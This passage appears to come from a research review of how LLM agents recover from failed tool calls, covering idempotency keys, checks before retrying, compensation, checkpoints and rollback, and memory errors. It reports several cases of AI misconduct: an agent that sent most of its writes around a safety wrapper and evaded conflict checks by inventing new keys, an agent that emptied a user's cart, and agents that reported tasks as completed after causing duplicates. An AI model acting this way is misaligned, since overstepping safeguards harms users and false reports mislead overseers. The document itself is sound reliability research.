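| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 77 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| gpt-4-turbo | 8 of 24 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| gpt-4o | 6 of 22 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| llama3-70b | 3 of 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| deepseekcoder-33b | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four others | 2 of 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 30 of 143 | 20 | 4 | 6 |

The three deletions by gpt-oss-20b emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. The model also made errors in writes it was attempting for the first time, including an order for a product nobody had asked for and an address with the text of a message in place of the street. A monitor that checks for repeated calls would miss such errors. Trofimov and Novikov tested one that detected 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries.

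The estimate of about one in four is weak evidence about current models. Only 9 of the 200 sampled blocks came from models released in 2026, and a single setup of gpt-oss-20b accounts for more than half of the confirmed cases. The harm rate was lower for models from 2025 and 2026 (14.6%) than for older ones (29.5%), but without gpt-oss-20b the newer group has only five cases, one of them harmful.

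Nearly all the confirmed cases also involve the shopping app. In 48 further cases the snapshots showed no change from the failed block, yet 20 of the recoveries were harmful. Most of those followed writes to file, mail and payment apps, which the snapshots covered only partly, so the rate outside shopping is unknown. The study doesn't compare these cases with blocks that failed before changing anything, so an agent that ordered the wrong product after an error might have ordered it anyway.

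### Giving each operation a key

Payment services have long had a way to make retries safe. The client attaches an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended operation:

1. Before the first attempt, the agent or its harness creates a key, such as `order-7f3a`, and sends it with the order.
2. The shop carries out the order and stores its reply under that key.
3. The reply gets lost, so the agent sends the same order again with the same key.
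4. The shop finds the key and returns the stored reply without placing a second order.

If a request reuses an idempotency key with different details, the service rejects it. Keys prevent duplicates only if the service supports them and the first attempt included one, because a key added later has nothing to match. Services eventually delete old keys, and after that a retry can repeat the action.

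Trofimov and Novikov ran a small pilot to test whether a model could supply the keys itself. They replayed 17 episodes up to the failed block and let gpt-oss-20b continue. A wrapper around the shop's functions asked for a key with each operation and returned the stored result if the model reused a key. Harm occurred in 6 of the 17 continuations without the wrapper and in 5 with it. The model had bypassed the wrapper for most of its write requests (503 of 823). When the researchers blocked the bypass, harm occurred in 7 continuations. These differences are too small to support a conclusion.

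The keys failed because the model gave the same operation a new key each time it rewrote the code. In another version of the test, the researchers set the keys for the failed block's calls themselves. The wrapper then reported three conflicts when the model repeated finished work, and the model got past all three by choosing a new key. A model can reuse a key only if it recognises that its new code repeats an old operation, and if it recognised that, it might not have repeated the operation. The test used one small model and one prompt, so it can't show how common the problem is.

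### Deriving the key from the call

The harness could instead compute the key from the call's content, so that two calls to the same function with the same arguments get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov checked which calls this would have matched in the recorded runs, using three ways to compare arguments. The strictest compared everything except login details, and the loosest compared only the target object, quantities and amounts.

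The 30 harmful recoveries contained 132 harmful writes, of which 100 to 118 would have matched an earlier call. The method would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 16 of the 20 duplications and in at most 2 of the 4 deletions. It would have missed at least the wrong first-time write in each of the other six recoveries, because the wrong order or record had no earlier call to match.

The same rule would have blocked at least 250 writes that the tasks required, across 30 episodes, 23 of which had no harm. For example, an agent may clear the cart after the shop rejects an order and then have to add the same product again with an identical call. An agent might also respond to a block by changing the arguments, so even the figures for harmful writes are upper bounds.

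*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a key for detecting duplicate calls, computed from the agent's name, the type of action, its content and the time, rounded to a fixed period. Including the time lets the agent deliberately repeat an action later. But if the agent itself sends the call again just after a period ends, the repeat gets a new key and isn't recognized as a duplicate.

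### Checking before a retry

*Verified Tool Calls* also gives an algorithm for a wrapper that checks whether a timed-out call took effect before sending it again:

1. Send the call with its key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, stop there.
3. If the outcome is uncertain, wait briefly and read the service's current state.
4. If the intended result is there, treat the call as successful.
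5. If it isn't there, send the call again with the same key.
6. If the reading is inconclusive, wait longer and check again.

The check has to cover every field that matters. An invoice row may exist but lack its amount, and a check only for the row's existence would miss that.

In simulated tests with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite at the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, and the comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full wrapper, so most of the gain seems to come from the check.

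A check can be accurate when the agent makes it and still mislead if the original request is slow. Suppose a charge request times out. The agent checks 20 seconds later, finds no charge and sends another request. Then, 90 seconds after the timeout, the first request also goes through, and the customer pays twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how often agents duplicate requests after network faults, using 25,930 episodes with simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. When a request had taken effect and only the reply was lost, six leading models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes, with rates of 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. When the network delivered a request twice without any error message, they ended up with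 duplicates in 74% of episodes.

Li proves that no method that relies on checking alone can avoid duplicate effects. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within time T when the original request never ran. It must then retry by T. If the original request is instead slow and its effect becomes visible only after T, the agent sees exactly the same things up to T, so it also retries, and the original request adds a second effect.

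Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait achieved this in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) states that a retry after a timeout is justified only when the original key protects it or there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. A check that finds nothing isn't such proof. The table shows how many effects each choice leaves behind in the three situations consistent with that result.

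| Agent's choice | First attempt never ran | First attempt still running | First attempt finished, but the check is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or stop and report it as unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the original key produces one effect in every column. A retry with a different key may also produce one effect, but only by luck, so RetryBench scores the decision separately from its result.

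Liu and colleagues then gave models a prompt that explained these rules and stated the original key. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used it correctly in all 40 decisions, whatever else the prompt contained. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna also did so in all 40 when the prompt contained no second key. When the researchers added an invalid key labelled "Alternative key string", Luna still chose the right key 39 times. When they labelled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", Luna chose the right key only 10 times, used the invalid one 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. New wordings produced a similar gap.

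All three models ran without a reasoning phase and made a single decision, so their scores may not carry over to longer tasks. In a second experiment, with no keys and no full explanation of what the check could prove, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options, though the order should not affect the decision.

Li's agents had less trouble using keys than working with services that offered none. When every service accepted keys, agents attached one in 98% of the episodes with a fault. Across four models, duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for slow requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. The 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key produced no duplicates. The remaining duplicates came from 56 retries whose first attempt had no key and two in which the agent made up a new key, for instance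 by adding `-retry1` to the old one.

These agents reused keys far more reliably than the model in Trofimov and Novikov's pilot. They were mostly stronger models, and they were repeating a single call that had just timed out, which is easier to recognise as the same operation than a call inside rewritten code. Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended operation and replace any other key the model supplies. This is simple after a timeout, but after a rewrite the harness has to work out which new call corresponds to which old one, and it can't do that from the calls' content alone.

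Some harness features meant to help made things worse in Li's tests. Automatic retries that the model couldn't see cut the share of episodes with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%. When GPT-6 Sol was told that another layer would check before any repeat, it asked the human operator less often, and its duplicate rate after slow requests rose from 50% to 71%. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate.

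### Holding changes back until the work succeeds

Retrying is safer if a failed attempt leaves nothing behind. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer between an agent and its tools that delays changes until the whole task has passed its checks. It sends file edits to a private copy of the workspace, where the agent can see them while the real files stay unchanged. Messages and other outside actions go into a queue called the outbox. If the task passes, Cordon copies the edits into the real workspace and releases the queue. Otherwise, it discards both the edits and the queue.

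Cordon can itself crash in the middle, so before copying anything it writes a list of the intended changes. After a restart, it does the following:

- If no command had started, it cancels the task.
- If a command had run partway, it asks a person to review, because it can't tell how far the command got.
- If it had written the list of changes, it compares the list with the files and then finishes or reverses the copying.
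- If it had already sent an outside action, it sends it again only with evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

In 15 scripted trials covering five kinds of failure, Cordon removed every leftover change, and every follow-up task worked. Git's `restore` and `reset` commands typically left 73 differences, mainly because they ignore files that Git doesn't track. Running `reset` and then `clean` worked in 12 of the 15 trials but missed changed file permissions. The trials used no language model, so they test only the undo mechanism.

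Holding changes back works better for files than for online purchases. If Cordon queued all three calls from the shopping example, the shop couldn't report the missing payment card until Cordon released them. By then the product would be in the cart and the address in the account, as they would be without Cordon. Chen and colleagues therefore promise a full undo only for local changes that pass through their system.

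### Offsetting changes that have already happened

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine holding back with compensation for actions that have already gone through. Someone first has to sort each tool's effects into three classes:

- Atomix runs reversible actions, such as a hotel reservation, at once and keeps a way to offset them.
- It delays actions that can wait, such as writing a local file.
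- It holds irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the end.

In one Atomix example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, then writes a confirmation email. The reservations go through immediately because later steps may need their details. Atomix holds the email, and the agent gets a message that the email is queued. If every step works, Atomix sends the email. If a step fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations that went through, starting with the latest because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

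For the failed purchase, this would mean deleting the new address and then removing one copy of the product from the cart. Emptying the cart instead would repeat the mistake that gpt-oss-20b made in three recoveries.

Compensation alone can't recall a sent email. In tests with 500 workflows that should not have sent an email, an approach using only compensation sent 400, and Atomix sent none. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email, Atomix sent 300. In customer-service tasks with faults in 30% of tool calls, Atomix completed 57% cleanly, and six of the other methods completed 0 to 7%. Returning to a saved state and replaying reached 53%, but with 30 tasks per method, that is too close to Atomix's result to tell which is better.

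Even a successful compensation may not undo every effect of the original action. A hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and a customer who gets a refund has still seen the double charge. If a task has two irreversible actions and the second fails after the first succeeds, Atomix can only record which one happened.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, add compensation to existing agents by logging every tool call. After an error, their system first retries if the problem looks temporary. If that fails, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it rolls back:

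1. It reads the log and works out which calls depended on which.
2. It goes through them in reverse and looks up each call's counterpart, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight".
3. It takes the details the counterpart needs from the original call, such as the booking reference in the airline's reply.
4. It runs the counterpart and tells the agent what it has undone.

The counterparts come from the tools' descriptions or the developer, and if neither provides one, a language model guesses. If the system still finds no counterpart, it assumes that the call had no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification. It is risky, since sending an email or deleting a file may have no counterpart precisely because nobody can undo it. A safer rule would treat such a call as irreversible until someone says otherwise.

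Trofimov and Novikov point out that compensation also requires knowing which writes took effect. Cancelling a booking that never went through may only produce an error, but refunding a charge that never happened gives money away.

### A half-applied database migration

Programmers have dealt with the same questions in database migrations for much longer. The tool golang-migrate runs numbered scripts and keeps a one-row table, `schema_migrations`. According to Sourcegraph's *How to troubleshoot a dirty database*, the `version` column holds the version the database is on or moving to, and the `dirty` column shows whether a migration is in progress.

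golang-migrate sets a dirty flag before it runs a migration script and clears it afterwards. If the script fails, the flag stays set and blocks further migrations, according to the tool's documentation. The flag shows that a migration started and didn't finish, but not how much of the script took effect.

Suppose an agent moves a MySQL database from version 15 to 16 with two statements:

1. `ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN product_code VARCHAR(20);`
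2. `ALTER TABLE orders ADD CONSTRAINT fk_orders_products FOREIGN KEY (product_code) REFERENCES products (code);`

The second statement would allow only product codes that exist in the `products` table. It fails because that table doesn't require its codes to be unique. The new column already exists, and the migration table now lists version 16 as dirty.

In PostgreSQL, the agent could have put both statements in one transaction, and the failure would have undone the added column. PostgreSQL stores most changes to a database's structure in the same way as ordinary data, so it can roll them back together. MySQL ends the current transaction whenever it reaches a statement like these and makes the change permanent, so a later rollback can't undo it.

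The agent may next try the "down" script, which should reverse the migration. Atlas (2025), the maker of a competing tool, shows that golang-migrate rejects this too, with the message "Dirty database version" and an instruction to fix the problem and force a version. Even without this check, the script would fail immediately if its first step were to remove the rule that the second statement should have created.

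The `force` command can clear the flag, but it repairs nothing. Ory's *talos migrate force*, the manual page for one such command, warns that it rewrites the version table without looking at the database's structure, and tells users to make a verified backup first. Both obvious choices are wrong here:

- After `force 15`, the agent can run migration 16 again, but the first statement fails because the column already exists.
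- After `force 16`, no error appears, but the rule is still missing. The database will accept orders for products that don't exist, and later migrations will assume that it can't.

The second mistake is more dangerous because it marks unfinished work as done. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring language-model applications, tells users to check whether the migration took effect partly or not at all before forcing the matching version. In MySQL, `SHOW CREATE TABLE orders;` lists the table's columns and rules, and `SHOW PROCESSLIST;` shows whether the migration is still running. The second check matters because the dirty flag looks the same during a normal migration as after a failed one.

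| What the agent finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The migration is still running | Wait |
| None of its changes are there | Correct the script, force 15 and run it again |
| Some changes are there, and the rest can follow safely | Apply only the missing statements, then force 16 |
| Some changes are there, and nothing uses them yet | Undo them, force 15, correct the script and run it again |
| Undoing would delete data, or the state is unclear | Leave the flag in place and ask |

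In the example, finishing means making the product codes unique, running the second statement by hand and forcing version 16. This works only if no two products share a code. If some do, someone who knows the shop has to decide which code is right. The agent should also correct the script, or it will fail at the same point on other copies of the database.

Reversing the migration means dropping the new column. That is safe while the column is empty, but if the shop's software has already started storing product codes there, the agent would delete them. Sourcegraph tells users to run the migration's code by hand and then clear the flag. That works when the migration made no changes before it failed, but here the full script would stop at its first statement.

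Putting each statement in its own migration would have avoided most of this. MySQL's all-or-nothing guarantee covers single statements, so if the second had failed, the database would have been fully at version 16, with the column in place and only version 17 to correct.

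## Returning to an earlier state

An agent can return to a point before a mistake instead of undoing the mistake piece by piece. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the environment, the agent's record of its work, or both, and a rollback restores that copy. Restoring the environment removes stray files, stale locks and half-finished edits without anyone having to find each one. But a rollback restores only what the checkpoint saved, and it also discards any correct work the agent did after the checkpoint.

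### What a checkpoint has to contain

For an agent working in a sandbox, the next step depends on the files, the running programs and the model's context. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, define a consistent point in a run as

P_k = (L_k, F_k, R_k)

where L_k is the logged context after action k, F_k is the file system and R_k is the state of the running programs. All three have to come from the same moment between two actions. Belayer is a system for training agents, and it deals with crashes rather than with an agent's own mistakes, but the definition fits both.

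Common tools each save only part of the state of an agent and its environment. A conversation log saves the agent's context. Git saves committed files but not installed packages or running programs. A snapshot of the sandbox's disk saves all the files but not the memory of running programs. CRIU, a Linux tool, saves running programs with their memory but leaves out the files on disk.

Combining two of these tools can restore a state that never existed if they run at different times. Suppose an agent moves a web server from port 3000 to 3001 after the disk snapshot but before CRIU saves the server. After a restore, the settings file contains 3000 while the server listens on 3001.

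Belayer freezes the sandbox to save a checkpoint after an action finishes, while the model is writing its next response. The checkpoint becomes usable only when its files and processes are both completely saved and linked to the matching context. Saving delays the agent only if it takes longer than the model's response. In tests, Belayer recovered from sandbox failures 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the baseline.

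The definition covers only what is inside the sandbox. Zhou and colleagues assume that the sandbox stops the agent from changing anything outside it, which is reasonable in training but not for an agent that books flights.

### Local and remote changes together

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends checkpoints to outside services. In one example, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If a rollback restores only the local files, it removes the report but leaves the database changed.

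Planarian sends the agent's calls to outside services through a proxy. For a database, the proxy saves the rows that a statement will change, runs the statement, and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. It can later undo the change by restoring the old values and deleting any added rows. If the proxy can't make a call reversible, it rejects the call without running it.

To create a checkpoint, Planarian does the following:

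1. It waits for current commands and outside calls to finish, and blocks new ones.
2. It freezes the programs in the sandbox.
3. It saves the processes with CRIU and takes a snapshot of the files.
4. It notes its position in the list of outside calls.
5. It unfreezes the programs.

To roll back to an earlier point, the system stops the sandbox, reverses the outside calls made since that point, starting with the latest, and then restores the files and processes.

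Planarian keeps the existing context and supplies a message that describes the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts. The harness adds this message to the conversation. The model can then learn from the failed attempt, but its older messages still describe changes that have been undone.

In system and database administration tasks, all this added 1 to 3% to completion time. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could retry from saved points scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. The game result is weak evidence about ordinary work, because a game is easy to save and its score shows immediately whether a retry went better.

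The prototype can reverse only changes to SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If a colleague corrects a customer's address after the agent has edited that row, restoring the old row also erases the colleague's correction.

### Two copies of the same failed run

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether returning to an earlier state helps an agent that is stuck. The system saves the context and the files in the working folder at every model response. The agent gets two extra tools, one of which lists up to 80 earlier points with a summary of what happened after each. The other returns the agent to a chosen point and requires it to write a note that it will find there.

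The main tests used MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 hidden requirements each. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. A run ends in failure when five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

The researchers took 50 runs by GPT-5.4 that had ended this way and made two copies of each, with identical files and context. Both copies received a prompt that described the repeated failure and asked for a different approach, and both got a fresh count of five. Only one copy in each pair could rewind. The copies that could rewind completed 15 of the 50 tasks (30%), compared with 4 (8%) for those that could not.

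The pairing rules out differences in difficulty between the two groups. But the researchers chose runs in which continuing had already failed five times, so the result applies to stuck agents, not to every agent that notices a mistake. Some tasks may also appear more than once among the 50, since GPT-5.4 failed only about 31 of the 82 tasks in each round.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved in complete runs. After each rejected submission, an agent that restarts gets fresh files and an empty context, along with notes on its earlier failures. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a separate set of 89 command-line tasks.

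| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue in place | 62.2 | 33.7 | 78.7 |
| Restart with notes | 78.0 | 43.1 | 70.8 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 | 83.1 |

AgentRewind did best in every column, although its lead over restarting with GPT-5.4 mini is not statistically clear. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps, time or tokens and do not report total time or tokens, so the resources these gains required are unknown. The agent also learned of each failure from a reliable checking program, which ordinary work often lacks.

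One task shows how the strategies differ. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately malformed ones that had to stay unchanged. In two runs, it ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images.

The agent that continued in place tried to recreate the files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent that could rewind went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its finished repairs and met all ten requirements. The restarting agent got the original files back every time but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement.

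### Restoring only one part

Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time. The table shows the share of MettleBench tasks that GPT-5.4 solved.

| What the agent has after going back | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Earlier files, earlier context and a note | 87.8% |
| Earlier files and a note, but the current context | 65.9% |
| Earlier files and earlier context, but no note | 51.2% |
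| Earlier context and a note, but the current files | 43.9% |
| No option to go back | 62.2% |

Rewinding the context without restoring the files did worst, much worse than continuing without going back. It creates the mismatch that Pakhomov and colleagues studied, in which the history shows no error but the environment still contains it. Going back without a note also did worse than continuing, probably because the agent could repeat the failed attempt without knowing it.

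AgentRewind's checkpoints are incomplete by Belayer's definition because they don't include running programs. They also leave out empty folders and most file permissions. If the working folder is a Git repository, a rollback restores the project's files but not its Git history, so the agent's later commits remain. Working in a Git repository is common in everyday programming, but only 2 of the 82 tasks were set up this way, so the benchmark hardly tests this problem.

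### Keeping the lesson

The note also has to stay true after the rollback. "I have the key" becomes false if the agent returns to a point before it found the key, while "The key is in the drawer" remains useful. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), on this distinction.

In RIR, the model also reviews its own run. It does this when the agent asks to go back, or after an interval of four to eight steps, which is shorter if the model judged the situation urgent at the last review. If it decides to roll back, it first narrows the search to one stretch of the run. It then picks the latest checkpoint before the problem appeared, to preserve as much work as possible.

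The memory that the agent keeps after a rollback contains the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It does not include the agent's current situation, which comes from the restored checkpoint.

In one household task, the agent had to put a soap bottle on the toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. RIR returned to a point before the agent took the spray bottle and kept its notes on the cabinets it had searched. The agent then tried the countertop and found the soap bottle.

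Yu and colleagues tested RIR on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and general questions that require web searches and files (GAIA). The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved across the three.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method (ReAct) | 39.2 | 62.9 | 71.9 |
| Restart with a written lesson (Reflexion) | 43.9 | 58.1 | 73.5 |
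| Earlier rollback method (GA-Rollback) | 41.0 | 47.7 | 70.0 |
| RIR | 47.0 | 69.4 | 76.5 |

Returning to an earlier state does not in itself help an agent. Compared with using no recovery method, GA-Rollback gave worse results with two of the three models, and restarting gave worse results with one.

On ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V3 solved 76.8% of tasks with the full method (rollback and lesson), 70.5% with the lesson alone, and 69.4% with rollback alone. The full method took an average of 42.4 steps and 9.9 extra model calls per task, compared with 36.5 and 8.1 for the lesson alone. It rolled back slightly less than once per task. For Qwen3-14B, the three versions were within three points of each other, or about seven of the 271 tasks, which is too close to rank them.

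The lesson can also be wrong, and rolling back does not remove it. In another household task, the agent needed a cloth but first picked up a hand towel. It could hold only one object, so every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer concluded that the cloth could not be picked up. The fourth rollback returned the agent to the start with empty hands, but it took the towel again, and the lesson in its memory still discouraged it from trying the cloth. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

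### How far back to go

An agent has to go back far enough to remove the cause of the failure, but if it goes back further than that, it has to redo good work and may get it wrong the second time.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, compared starting points for 83 failed runs by EvoCUA-32B, a model that operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard. Another model marked the error step, where each run first went off course. EvoCUA then made five new attempts from each of these points:

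- the very beginning
- the step just before the error
- a random earlier step
- a recovery step that a model had chosen as the best place to resume

To reach the later points, the researchers reset the machine and replayed the recorded actions.

Returning to any of the three later points, even the random one, led to more successes than starting over from the beginning. The advantage was largest when the agent had one or a few attempts and shrank as the number rose to five. Starting over can therefore catch up if retries take few resources. The experiment also assumes an exact return to the chosen point, and the researchers left out runs they could not replay.

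An agent using ordinary desktop software often can't reset and replay, so it has to undo its actions by hand. Bang and colleagues tested this by having agents make a deliberate error and then checking whether they could restore the earlier state. Because screenshots can miss a change to a hidden settings file, they also replayed the remaining actions of a successful run from the restored state and checked that the task still succeeded.

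Agents seldom restored the earlier state on their own. Explicit instructions to do so raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, but EvoCUA still almost always failed.

On complete tasks, adding a recovery stage raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.3 to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 38.8 to 41.6%, but lowered EvoCUA's from 54.9 to 51.6%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are only weak evidence that poor recovery does harm. Individual runs show how it could do harm. After each attempted recovery, the harness cut the history back to the target point, even if the screen did not match that point. After one such cut, an agent tried to scroll through a font menu that was no longer open.

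Returning to the wrong point also reduced success in the tests by Yu and colleagues. On ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B solved 79.7% of tasks with RIR's two-stage choice of checkpoint and 72.0% when it chose in a single stage. It solved 71.6% when it always returned to the start and 75.6% when it kept the lesson without rolling back. Always returning to the start also took about ten more steps per task than RIR.

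### How often restoring would have been enough

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) analyzes 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. It concludes that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original fault would have been enough in 35 runs (37%). In 56 runs (59%), the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already spread to state shared by several agents.

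Finding the right point to return to would also have been difficult. The fault typically arose 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had already labelled, the fault came before the step they had marked as decisive.

A language model made these judgements from written rules. Nobody tested the judgements by rerunning the agents, and the study didn't check how far human annotators would agree. The 88 labelled runs all come from one collection of failed question-answering tasks, and none of them changed a shared or outside system. The study therefore can't show how often restoring an earlier state fails because a payment or message has already been sent.

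The 37% isn't an upper limit for rollback either, because the question was only about restoring the agent's state. If the agent also had a note from the failed attempt, it might choose a different plan, as it did in some of the AgentRewind runs. A note would be less likely to help if the task description was wrong from the start.

### What a rollback can miss or destroy

A rollback can't unsend an email or recall a payment, and it can lead the agent to repeat these actions. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, then damages a spreadsheet and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. The payment has gone through, but the restored context has no record of it, so the agent pays again. Wang and colleagues cite two papers on restored agents repeating actions that had already taken effect, including payments.

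An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment after a rollback only if the key survives the rollback. If the agent created the key after the checkpoint, the rollback removes it from the context, and the second payment gets a new key. The harness therefore has to keep outside actions, their keys and their receipts in a log that rollbacks don't change, and show the agent the relevant entries after each rollback.

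AgentRewind restores the results of earlier steps from its log instead of running those steps again, so it doesn't repeat actions on outside systems from before the checkpoint. But it doesn't prevent the agent from repeating actions it took after the checkpoint, which may happen as the agent continues.

Restoring a whole folder can remove a file that a colleague saved there after the checkpoint. Before a rollback, the harness can compare the files changed since the checkpoint with the agent's logged edits. Any change the agent didn't make is a reason to stop or to restore only selected files. Saving a copy of the current state first lets the agent retrieve useful work that the rollback removes.

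### Starting afresh or repairing in place

Restarting was not consistently better than continuing in the experiments. With GPT-5.4, it scored 16 points higher on MettleBench but 8 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0. One possible reason is that many MettleBench tasks involve operations that destroy information later edits can't recover, such as overwriting a source file.

The case for starting over is strongest when the error has destroyed something the agent can't rebuild, all the agent's changes are inside a sandbox, and little good work would be lost. Starting over also makes sense when a wrong plan shaped nearly everything that followed, provided the agent starts again with a note about what was wrong with the plan.

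If a long run contains good work from before the error, there is better evidence for returning to a point just before the damage than for restarting completely. The evidence for going back is strongest when an agent is stuck and can detect this with a reliable check. A single failed check isn't a good reason to discard the work, since GPT-5.4 completed 62% of the MettleBench tasks without returning to an earlier state.

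Repairing in place is safer when changes have reached outside services or other people have since worked on the same data. It also suits small, well-understood leftovers such as one stray file, although these experiments didn't test such cases separately. The agent can still use a checkpoint for part of the repair. In the invoice example, it could restore only the spreadsheet, keep the payment and its receipt in the record, and add a note that the spreadsheet was restored to its earlier version.

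## Errors carried from one run to the next

A new run starts with an empty context, but the agent still inherits whatever earlier runs saved. Errors can reach it through notes, memory, code, and the files that agents share to divide up their work.

### Repeating stored solutions

Some agents store every finished task with their solution. When a new task arrives, the harness looks up the most similar old ones and adds them to the prompt as examples. If an old solution was wrong, the agent may copy it, and the copy can become an example for later tasks.

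Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents, mostly using the model GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. It received four examples for each of 2,392 questions.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds. It received one example for each of 2,000 traffic situations.
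- CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in network traffic. It received three examples for each of 1,200 cases.

The agents started with 100 or 180 stored examples, and the researchers compared four policies for adding more. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent adds to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
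| Every solution | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Solutions that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Solutions that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Filtering with a language model nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, but AgentDriver still did worse with that filter than with its original memory. The filter in the last row stood in for a careful human reviewer. It worked best because it used the correct answers, which an agent usually doesn't have in real use.

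Xiong and colleagues also found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove that agents copy, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

A second comparison gives better evidence. The researchers gave AgentDriver the same examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones, and it performed better from early on. This gap widened over more tasks when the agent stored everything or used the language model as a filter. The errors in the stored solutions therefore hurt performance, and the harm accumulated.

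Deleting examples that had led to poor results improved all three agents' performance by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points when the researchers judged the results against the correct answers. When a language model judged them, the same policy lowered CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the judge had removed good examples. Deleting examples that the agent rarely retrieved was safer, cutting the memory by 60 to 85% and lowering performance by at most 1.5 points.

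### Rules drawn from earlier runs

Agents can also save short lessons instead of whole solutions. A wrong lesson may come back after it is deleted, because it influenced the agent's earlier actions and the agent may draw the same lesson again from the record of them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

The researchers tested three newer models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B, on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and could add to its memory as it worked. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on other tasks.

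Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents without memory solved about 41% of the test tasks. Agents with stored rules drawn from the records of earlier runs solved 49.0%, and agents with the full records solved 53.5%. With the best method, agents solved 59.9%. They also had the full records, but could write new guidance from them for each task, which they discarded afterwards.

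In four of the combinations, the researchers also tested letting the agent keep its guidance for later tasks. Success was 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points lower than when the agent discarded the guidance. The largest drop was for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its result with no memory.

A correct rule can also distract an agent if it doesn't apply to the task, so these results don't show that the rules were wrong. In a small test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 20% with deliberately wrong rules, 23% with no rules and 40% with correct rules. The difference between wrong rules and no rules is about one task.

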